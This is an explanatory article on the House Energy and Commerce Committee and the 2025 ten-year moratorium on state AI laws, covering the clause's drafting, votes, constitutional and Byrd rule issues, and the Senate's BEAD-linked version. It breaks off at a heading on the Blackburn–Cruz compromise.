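# The House Energy and Commerce Committee and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

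## The committee, its power over AI and the origin of the moratorium idea

The Committee on Energy and Commerce is a standing (permanent) committee of the US House of Representatives. In May 2025 its Republican majority included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred the enforcement of state and local AI rules without creating federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. At the time, state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. The dispute was therefore about both who should write the rules and whether anyone should write them yet. It has continued through 2026.

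### Jurisdiction and members

The House Energy and Commerce Committee dates from 14 December 1795, when the House wanted a permanent body to handle its constitutional power over commerce among the states. The committee claims on its website to have the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee, meaning one that writes the laws behind federal programs and regulation rather than the yearly spending bills. The committee's Democrats list health care, nuclear facilities, the internet, privacy, data security and consumer protection among its subjects.

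The U.S. House of Representatives' *Rule X* (2017) lists each committee's subjects but does not list AI separately, so an AI bill goes to the committee responsible for the subjects it affects. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection, which covers a bill on what a company must tell chatbot users, and interstate commerce, which covers a bill to stop states from regulating products sold across state lines. Within the committee, both bills would usually go to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which covers privacy and oversees the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Subcommittee on Communications and Technology handles telecommunications and networks.

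Two other House committees can also claim jurisdiction over AI. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for AI. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, antitrust and civil liberties, and one of its subcommittees has "artificial intelligence" in its name. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed the moratorium, testified before the Judiciary Committee later in 2025 at a hearing on national versus state AI rules.

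In 2025 Energy and Commerce had 54 members, 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats. If every member voted, Republicans could win even if two of them sided with the Democrats. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, became chair in January 2025. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, a meeting where members debate, amend and vote on a text. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who had chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023, led the Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress and was the committee Republican who came closest to being an AI specialist. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had worked mostly on privacy and data brokers. Obernolte and Trahan both put forward AI bills after the moratorium failed.

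### Privacy bills and AI hearings before 2025

The committee had already fought twice over state privacy laws. In July 2022 it approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Pallone sponsored, by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor. Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who was then Speaker, objected that it would weaken protections Californians already had. In April 2024 Guthrie's predecessor, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and Senator Maria Cantwell published a draft of a second bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. The committee scheduled a markup for 27 June but cancelled it shortly before it was due to begin.

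The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that both bills would have displaced only certain state privacy laws and left others in place, including consumer protection and civil rights laws. Some members still thought the bills overrode too much state law, while others thought they overrode too little. Support for overriding state law did not divide simply by party. In 2022 Pallone, a Democrat, was willing to accept it in exchange for a federal standard.

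The committee had held hearings on AI but passed little legislation on it. In autumn 2023 its subcommittees held AI hearings on data privacy as groundwork for AI rules (18 October), the power grid (19 October), communications networks (14 November) and health care (29 November). On 13 December the full committee questioned federal officials about their agencies' AI work. On 9 April 2025 it heard from technology executives, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt, about energy supply and competition with China. None of these hearings was about a moratorium on state AI laws.

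### Preemption and the budget route

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where it conflicts with state law. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when federal law regulates a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law or when it contradicts a state rule.

The form of preemption determines how much power the states keep. The federal minimum wage is a familiar example of floor preemption. Congress has set it at $7.25 an hour, but states may require more, and about thirty do. If Congress made $7.25 a ceiling instead, no state could require more than that.

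A moratorium fits neither form well, because it sets no federal standard. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, denies that it is preemption. Her *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025) calls it a way to "shackle the states without doing much in their stead". The label is debatable, since the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* classes as preemption a 1998 law that also took a power from the states and put nothing in its place. Her practical point holds either way, because people lose state rules under a moratorium without getting the national rule that a federal standard would give them.

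The Senate's voting rules help explain why the moratorium went into a budget bill. Ending debate on an ordinary bill there takes 60 of 100 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. A budget reconciliation bill can pass the Senate by simple majority after a limited debate. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that sets savings or spending targets for particular committees, and the text each committee writes is then combined into one bill. The 2025 resolution required Energy and Commerce to find at least $880 billion in savings over ten years, so the committee had to write a large budget text that spring with or without the moratorium.

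The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, limits what senators can put into such a bill. Any senator may object to a provision that changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on the objection, and keeping a provision that fails the test takes 60 votes. The House has no equivalent rule, so the committee could approve the moratorium and leave the problem to the Senate. The problem was serious because a bare order to states not to enforce their own laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Senators rewrote the clause in June 2025 to address this.

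### The "learning period"

Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government. On 29 May 2024 the institute published his call for a "learning period" moratorium on AI regulation, meant to limit both federal and state mandates. Under his proposal, Congress would create no new general-purpose AI regulator, allow no licensing schemes, block open-ended liability for algorithms, and preempt "confusing" state and local rules that interfere with a national market.

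Thierer argued that small firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to build on, needed room to grow before heavy rules arrived, and that lawmakers needed time to find out which of the predicted problems were real. Under his proposal, existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply to AI, and the states would keep some of their traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He took the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee within a week, on 4 June (Thierer, 2024).

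The moratorium idea reached Energy and Commerce through the committee's work on privacy. After the two bills failed, Guthrie set up a working group on a new privacy law, and its request for public comment also asked about the growing number of state AI laws. Thierer (2025) responded on 3 April with *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He noted that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He also quoted members of the committee. Obernolte had called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue", and Guthrie had warned against regulating the way Europe or California does.

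Thierer preferred full preemption, but he acknowledged in the filing that working out its scope was legally hard and politically contentious, and that Congress might not agree on what a federal framework should contain. He offered a moratorium as the "way out of this predicament". The strength of the idea is that Congress has to agree only that the states should wait, but its main weakness is that it gives Congress no reason to hurry.

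At a minimum, Thierer wanted to stop state laws aimed at the most powerful models. His example was California's SB 1047, which would have set safety rules for large models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The filing also asked Congress to consider stopping laws like Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems in important decisions about people. In later testimony to Energy and Commerce, Thierer described American developers as squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect".

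Neither the 2024 proposal nor the filing gives a number of years. A ten-year period came up on 8 May 2025, when Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing with four technology executives. Just before the hearing closed, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not introduce comprehensive AI rules, or some form of federal preemption (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, transcript, 2025).

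Sam Altman of OpenAI was "not sure what a 10-year learning period means" but liked the idea of one light-touch federal approach. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD wanted an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave agreed with both. Brad Smith of Microsoft came closest to saying yes outright, but in his version the federal government would take the lead on product safety and on reviews before release.

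This is thin evidence of industry support for the moratorium. The question combined two different things, and most of the answers addressed the second. The witnesses described a national rulebook, which a moratorium does not supply. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, while admitting to a growing fear that policy could go too far. This was still far from his position in 2023, when he asked Congress for an agency to license AI models, a contrast Goldman (2025) draws in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*.

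### The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model

Cruz had opened the hearing by citing a precedent. He said Congress enacted a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not stifle online commerce. Thierer had used the same law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, as a template in 2024, and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) had cited it that September.

The moratorium on internet taxes, which began in October 1998, was initially set to last three years, compared with the ten proposed for the moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), it barred states from putting new taxes on internet access (the monthly bill from a provider) and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. States could still tax a book bought online at the same rate as one bought in a shop.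 A grandfather clause let thirteen states that already taxed internet access continue to do so. Although the moratorium was originally temporary, Congress extended it eight times and made the ban on access taxes permanent in 2016.

Supporters say the act worked. *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom*, by the technology trade association CCIA, credits it with helping to unlock the internet's economic potential. Cruz linked it and the rest of the light-touch policy of the 1990s to five straight years of record productivity gains by 2000, though most of those years came before the act took effect. The Congressional Research Service concluded that untaxed access probably helped some people get online but that a blanket exemption was wasteful. It noted that only about 6 percent of people who stayed offline gave cost as their reason.

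The two measures have one real similarity. The ban on discriminatory taxes prohibited singling out online trade, and the AI clause likewise exempted generally applicable laws, which bind everyone alike. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) quotes Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that a state could therefore keep a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves by extending it to all similar systems, whether or not they use AI.

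The comparison fails on scope, because the AI clause was broader. A tax is well defined, and a state that may not tax internet access can still regulate the company that sells it. The AI clause covered regulation in general, including rules for automated decision systems, which are computational processes whose scores or recommendations materially influence or replace a human decision. Goodman thinks this might even cover a city's data-based system for deciding which buildings to inspect first. The AI clause would also have stopped states from enforcing laws they already had, whereas the 1998 act let existing taxes stand.

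The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the ban on taxing internet access could cost states and localities up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming all of them would otherwise tax it. Nobody can put a similar figure on the effects of ten years without state AI rules, because they depend on what AI systems do during that time.

Goodman also doubts that Congress has the power to bar state AI laws. Online sales in 1998 were plausibly interstate, but Tennessee might want rules for a teaching product that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court firmly rejected federal orders that forbid states to legislate. Obernolte's view that AI is interstate commerce is persuasive for a large model that one company trains and sells in every state, but much weaker for the school product. The moratorium clause did not distinguish between the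 two.

Lichfield, a former editor of *Wired*, accepts a pause on laws that constrain developers. But most state AI laws concern how people use the technology, for example in faked campaign videos or in hiring, and he thinks Congress would learn more about regulating those uses from fifty states trying different rules than from a freeze. He also reads Thierer's original plan as confined to developers. That reading is a little generous, since Thierer's 2024 piece already criticized Colorado's law, which covers businesses that deploy AI as well as its developers. Still, Thierer had meant to restrain Washington too, and to leave insurance and schools to the states. Energy and Commerce kept neither limit in the text it took up on 13 May 2025, five days after Cruz's hearing. It approved the text in a 26-hour markup, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite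 Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

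## The House clause of May 2025

Guthrie released the committee's budget text on Sunday, 11 May, two days before the markup. The moratorium was in Section 43201, under a heading about modernizing information technology. In the committee print, *Subtitle C—Communications* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025), subsection (a) of that section would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until 30 September 2035, to bring in commercial AI and retire outdated systems. Subsection (b) limited the spending to new business software for the department, AI models to make the department more efficient, and better cybersecurity.

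Subsection (c) provided that, for ten years from enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed AI laws, but they and their cities and counties could not have enforced them. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), it was unclear whether companies would become liable under those laws only after the ten years, or whether states could then investigate what companies had done during that period.

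The definitions in subsection (d) made the ban broad. An AI system was any tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. The definition of an automated decision system also covered scores and recommendations derived from statistical modeling or data analytics, so the system did not need to involve AI. A landlord who ranked applicants with an ordinary statistical formula could have been using one.

### The four-part exception

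A "rule of construction" listed the state laws that the ban would leave alone. In the committee print, a state could go on enforcing a law that:

- (A) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or helping people deploy it;
- (B) has the primary purpose and effect of streamlining procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that AI spreads more easily;
- (C) puts no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling, documentation or liability, for example) unless federal law imposes it, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on comparable systems that do not use AI; and
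- (D) charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

Because "and" joins the parts, the ordinary reading is that a law had to meet all four to survive. This reading is odd because a law can hardly have two different primary purposes, as (A) and (B) together would require. An ordinary consumer protection statute would also always fail, since no legislature passed it mainly to help AI, so the exemption for generally applicable laws in (C) would cover almost nothing. Reading the parts as four separate exceptions would be worse, because any law without a fee or bond would survive under (D) and the ban would block very little.

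Obernolte read the clause more simply. At a hearing on 21 May, he told critics to read the bill, saying that states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI. The hearing transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), also shows how confusing the wording was. Thierer thought the phrase about removing legal impediments described the moratorium's purpose, but it describes the state laws that are exempt. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, made the same mistake in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025).

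### What the House changed

The House passed a revised text, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints in full. The revision put "or" between (A) and (B), so a law could satisfy either one, but it still had to satisfy both (C) and (D). The drafters had reworked these lines and kept the "and" before the last test, which made it harder to argue that the word was a mistake.

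The ban now covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". It also applied only to a state's own laws, so a state attorney general could still have enforced federal AI rules. A new exception covered any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. The $500 million would now expire in September 2034, before the ban.

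A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the updates followed consultation with consumer protection groups. They also mentioned child sexual abuse material and the need to preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI. Hendrix and Lima-Strong report in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) that members of the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, added the criminal exception.

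That exception was narrow. A state could have prosecuted someone for making abusive images with AI, but it could not have used a civil AI law to fine the company whose product made them. The exception also would have given states a strange incentive to make breaking their AI rules a crime, since that was the surest way to keep the rules. The interstate commerce wording might have spared rules for a product made and used within one state, like Goodman's Tennessee teaching software, but few AI products stay within one state.

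### Three laws under both texts

The ban clearly covered Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI by name. The Act would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care, and it called for an annual impact assessment, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). It failed (A) and (B) because its purpose was to protect people from AI systems, and it failed (C) because it put requirements on AI alone. The House changes would not have exempted it, because companies sell such systems across state lines and the Act relied on civil enforcement.

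Colorado eventually repealed the Act itself. On 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The new law requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. In October, while the state was still working on the detailed rules, Crenshaw (2026) submitted *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asking for at least twelve months between final rules and compliance. The House clause would have blocked this law too, because its definition of an automated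 decision system has almost the same wording about influencing decisions.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices and images from unauthorized AI imitations, is harder to classify. If a court treated it as a law regulating AI, it would fail (A) and (B), because Tennessee passed it to protect performers. Under (C), the result could differ by provision. A rule against exploiting someone's voice without consent might count as generally applicable, because it can bind a human impersonator as well as a program, but a rule aimed at voice-cloning software could not. The House text would have exempted any criminal provisions but not the civil ones. It did not specify whether a singer's own lawsuit counts as enforcement by the state.

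The third law forbids racial discrimination in hiring and never mentions AI. Suppose an employer screens applicants with an AI tool that marks down Black candidates, and the state sues. If a law "regulating" AI means a law about AI, the ban does not apply and the state needs no exception. That interpretation is the best support for Obernolte's reading. If it means any law that restricts what an AI system may do, the state needs an exception. The statute meets (C) because it treats an AI tool and a paper test alike, and (D) because it charges no fee. But it fails (A) and (B) because the legislature did not write it to help AI spread. The House wording made it slightly more likely that the ban would apply, because a discrimination statute plainly limits a biased hiring tool even if it does not "regulate" one.

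A court would probably have found a way to uphold the statute, but employers could have plausibly challenged it for years. The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) predicted litigation over what counts as a generally applicable law. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the exceptions could reasonably be read to spare state privacy laws, but she warned in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) that the courts might not agree.

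### The votes

The committee's markup began at 2 p.m. on 13 May and ended at 4:17 p.m. the next day. Pallone proposed to strike the moratorium and lost 24–29. The committee then approved the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium, 29–24. The news outlet *The Markup* gave the committee's vote as 30–24, but according to the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), that was the vote on the health part.

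On 16 May the House Budget Committee voted against the whole package, as IAPP reported, but Republican leaders soon revived it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium before the floor vote, but the Rules Committee turned her down. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Members never voted on the moratorium separately from the rest of the package, which was dominated by taxes and spending, so the result is a poor measure of support for it.

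The committee held its hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, a week after approving the moratorium. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, said the hearing should have come first.

### The patchwork argument

Guthrie's opening statement at the hearing, which a colleague read for him, argued that state AI bills differed in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. It said that large companies could afford to deal with fifty sets of rules but startups could not. At the markup, Guthrie had also said that AI companies depend on facilities that cross state lines, such as data centers that draw power from another state. Obernolte based the case for the moratorium on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. He denied that it was a gift to large technology companies and said it would protect "two innovators in a garage".

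There was little evidence on cost. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who supported the moratorium, cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked about state laws, Heather did not know of good data on what Colorado's would cost. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, said his digital-asset startup had struggled against larger competitors because it had no legal team to check the rules state by state. But he wanted a national framework with some mandatory disclosure about AI models, and he warned that having no guardrails could cause real harm.

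The moratorium's opponents objected mainly to the lack of federal rules. Pallone agreed that the country needed strong federal legislation, but he said Republicans had no national bill ready. He noted that Obernolte's own AI task force had recommended studying preemption and defining its scope precisely. At the markup, Matsui, a California Democrat, cited her state's laws against harms that no federal law clearly covers. Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, quotes her calling the moratorium a "slap in the face to American consumers".

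Castor, a Florida Democrat, said the committee was putting the cart before the horse. She raised the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after interacting with a Character.AI chatbot. Thierer repeated that existing law covered harms from AI. Kak replied that lawsuits are slow and expensive and come too late when the harm is irreversible.

Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, cited a report that New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition in a way inconsistent with a city ordinance. Heather answered that this was a failure of enforcement, since the city already had a rule. But a ban on enforcing local AI rules could have covered that ordinance too.

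Nobody at the markup or the hearing argued that ten years was the right length. Obernolte said at the hearing that "no one wants this to be 10 years" and that he would prefer months, but he thought a long moratorium would motivate everyone to negotiate. At the markup he had said that the moratorium would apply only until Congress passed a preemptive law, according to a summary of the debate, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). The clause did not say that it would end early if Congress passed such a law, although a later Congress could have repealed it. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, accepted that preemption might suit AI but objected to the length. Polis supported the moratorium but preferred two to four years.

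Trahan agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but objected that the moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay. Obernolte, by contrast, said states had blocked the failed privacy bills because they felt attached to their own laws, and he wanted Congress to act before the same happened with AI. Pelosi's defense of California's privacy law in 2022 fits his account. But Trahan and Pallone blamed the 2024 failure on industry lobbying and Republican leaders, and a moratorium would have removed neither obstacle. Trahan's argument is stronger, because companies that wanted no rules would have gained from stalling during the moratorium's ten years.

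### A thousand bills

Guthrie said in his statement that there had been more than 1,000 state AI bills since January. Thierer made clear in his written testimony that this was a count of bills introduced. The figure was soon reported less precisely, and the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* referred to about 1,000 bills "enacted or pending".

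Most such bills never become law. In all of 2025, CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Totals depend on what each group counts as an AI bill. The Transparency Coalition, which supports state AI laws, had found only about 600 by mid-May.

The enacted laws also vary widely in importance. The Center for American Progress judged most of them minor or welcome to the industry, and cited an IAPP tracker that listed only five laws on private companies' use of AI across sectors. Kak said about half of all state proposals dealt with deepfakes.

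Even so, 131 laws in one year is a lot for a small company to check, and supporters could fairly expect the total to keep growing. But the number of laws does not show whether they conflict. A company can often satisfy several disclosure rules by following the strictest, at some cost. Complying with every state's law is impossible only when one state requires what another forbids, and no witness at the hearing described such a case. Thierer came closest when he noted that state bills define "artificial intelligence" differently.

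### Could Congress simply forbid enforcement?

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Goodman's objection rests on the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine, which bars the federal government from giving orders to state legislatures. Goodwin expected states to sue on that ground. Obernolte's appeal to interstate commerce addresses only part of the objection, because Congress can have power over a subject and still lack the power to give state governments orders about it.

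A better reply comes from *Murphy v. NCAA*, the case Goodman relies on. The Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, but it explained that Congress can preempt state law through a provision best read as regulating private parties. One of its examples was the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to enforce their own laws on fares and routes. Although Congress worded that act as an order to the states, the Court treated it as giving airlines a federal right to operate without such state controls.

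Supporters could likewise describe the AI clause as a ten-year right for developers and users to operate free of state AI rules. DLA Piper agreed that preemption does not require a separate federal AI law, but said preemption without one is uncommon. Opponents could answer that the right in the airline case came with federal limits, while the clause set none for AI. Hendrix thought it was unclear whether a challenge would succeed.

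The clause was most vulnerable where it would have stopped states from regulating themselves. Pallone noted that some state laws govern the AI that states and cities buy and use. A ban on enforcing those laws is hard to see as a right for private companies, because it would mainly dictate how a state runs its own offices.

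## The Senate version and the 99–1 vote

The House clause had to clear the Byrd rule before the Senate could pass it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that a provision that does not spend or raise money can still qualify if it changes the "terms and conditions" under which the government does so. A genuine term or condition, such as a rule on who qualifies for a tax credit, helps determine where the money goes.

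Obernolte tried to present the moratorium as a condition of this kind. At the May markup he said it was needed to "safeguard" the $500 million for the Commerce Department's computer systems, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. IT Brew's *How House Republicans are trying to modernize the Commerce Department* (2025) quotes him in June calling it "nonsensical" to spend half a billion dollars on AI if agencies had to deal with 50 state approaches.

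This argument has some merit, since if developers redesign or withdraw a product because of state rules, federal agencies cannot buy the original version. But the clause went far beyond products the department might buy. It would also have stopped states from enforcing rules on faked campaign videos. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had led the House AI task force with Obernolte, said the department could modernize without the clause.

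Precedent was also against the clause. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a higher federal minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated substantial budget effects, but she considered them incidental to a change in labor policy. Weil (2025), a law professor, pointed out in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the moratorium had a much weaker link to the budget than the minimum wage increase did.

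### Cruz ties the ban to broadband money

On 5 June Cruz published a version that tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that pays states to extend internet access. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the text. Cruz's version would have added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. It would have barred the Commerce Department from committing BEAD money to a state that enforced its AI laws during the next ten years, and allowed the department to take back money it had already committed.

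The Senate version of the ban kept most of the House wording, including the "and" that had made the House exceptions narrow. Haykel (2025) noted in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* that the Senate version dropped the exception for criminal provisions.

A grant condition fits the Byrd rule better than a bare prohibition because it affects who receives federal money. Legislative Procedure's *What the Byrd Rule Actually Does* describes an earlier reconciliation bill in which the Senate Commerce Committee attached new eligibility conditions to federal funding. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted Cruz's approach in a ruling announced on 21 June. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called the ruling a surprise.

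After the ruling, it remained unclear how much money was at stake. On 25 June Cruz released a revised text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million of the new $500 million to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. He said only states seeking part of the $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. But the draft applied the condition to all amounts available under "this section", and the Center for American Progress argued in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that those words meant the whole BEAD statute. Commerce had committed most of BEAD's original $42.45 billion to states but had not yet paid it out.

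MacDonough reopened her review. On 26 June, she advised Cruz to rewrite the provision, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the center. The next day, Senate Democrats announced that she had concluded it complied if the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled. A redraft released that day fixed nearly all the wording the center had criticized.

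### Utah's choice

Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* examined how the 25 June draft would have affected Utah. The state had a BEAD allocation of $317 million, which it had not yet passed on to internet providers, and a law requiring certain businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI.

On her reading, even if Utah wanted none of the new money, it would have had to certify that it was not enforcing its AI laws before it could pay its providers. If it refused, Commerce could have taken back the $317 million and offered it again with the ban attached, or given it to states that had agreed to the ban. On Cruz's reading, Utah could have ignored the new fund and carried on as before. If Commerce had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah's share would have been less than $4 million.

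The amendment Cruz brought to the floor on 30 June followed the narrower approach. In the text printed in the Congressional Record (2025), the ban applied only to states that accepted some of the new money. But if one of those states broke the ban, Commerce could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase not limited to the new money. Utah could therefore have put its $317 million at risk by accepting less than $4 million. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Cantwell still maintained that the whole fund was at risk, which Cruz denied.

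A cautious governor would probably have turned the money down. The ban would then not have applied in that state, which would have protected the state but defeated the aim of a national rule. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department would have administered the funding condition, nevertheless said the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". His claim would make sense only if nearly every state had to accept the condition.

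Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, identified another difficulty in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. The provision barred participating states from enforcing their AI laws but did not make the loss of grant money the only penalty. Courts had allowed airlines to sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so AI companies could probably have sued too. Arnold and Bullock argued that a right to sue for companies outside the grant agreement could not be a necessary condition of the grant. As far as they knew, MacDonough had not ruled on this point.

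### The constitutional test for grant conditions

Tying the ban to a grant also changed the constitutional argument. The anti-commandeering doctrine does not stop Congress from offering a state money in exchange for a policy. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Under *Dole*, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, be related to the federal purpose of the money, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The financial pressure must also not amount to compulsion.

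The Court found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, more than a tenth of the average state's budget, if the state refused to expand the program.

A voluntary $500 million fund would probably have passed the compulsion test, since a state could easily refuse a few million dollars. The link between broadband grants and AI laws was weaker, although letting BEAD pay for AI infrastructure would have strengthened it. A condition on the full $42.45 billion would have been much harder to defend. BEAD is far smaller than Medicaid, but states had already planned their networks around the money. Senators also could not agree on whether the condition applied to that money, so courts might well have found that states had no clear notice of what they were accepting.

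### The opposition and the supporters

Much of the resistance came from officials who would have lost power under the provision. Inside Privacy, another Covington blog, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. More than 260 state lawmakers signed one letter, according to MeriTalk. State officials told Andrews that the provision would undermine their authority and prevent them from protecting consumers (*US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors' letter, which warned that the provision would damage governors' ability to protect people in their states.

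Republican senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin publicly opposed the moratorium. Their colleague Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on state laws protecting children and performers, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act. On 18 June she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington state to discuss the harm to consumers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

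Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium. She called it "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and threatened to vote against the final bill if the Senate kept the moratorium. The House had passed its version by a single vote, so Republican leaders could not easily ignore her.

Parents also criticized the moratorium. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, wrote to lawmakers that without federal action it would let companies market dangerous products without accountability.

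Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the provision as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and named the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among its backers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers also supported it.

Supporters' main argument was still the cost of differing state rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called state-by-state compliance on a small budget "a complete barrier to entry". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a pause prioritized getting regulation right over doing it quickly. The National Retail Federation acknowledged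 there was much to learn from states already regulating AI, but wanted time for Congress to set national standards.

These supporters were asking for a national framework later, and the bill set no deadline for one. Lieu accepted that hundreds of different state rules were unwise, but he objected to "preempting with nothing".

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

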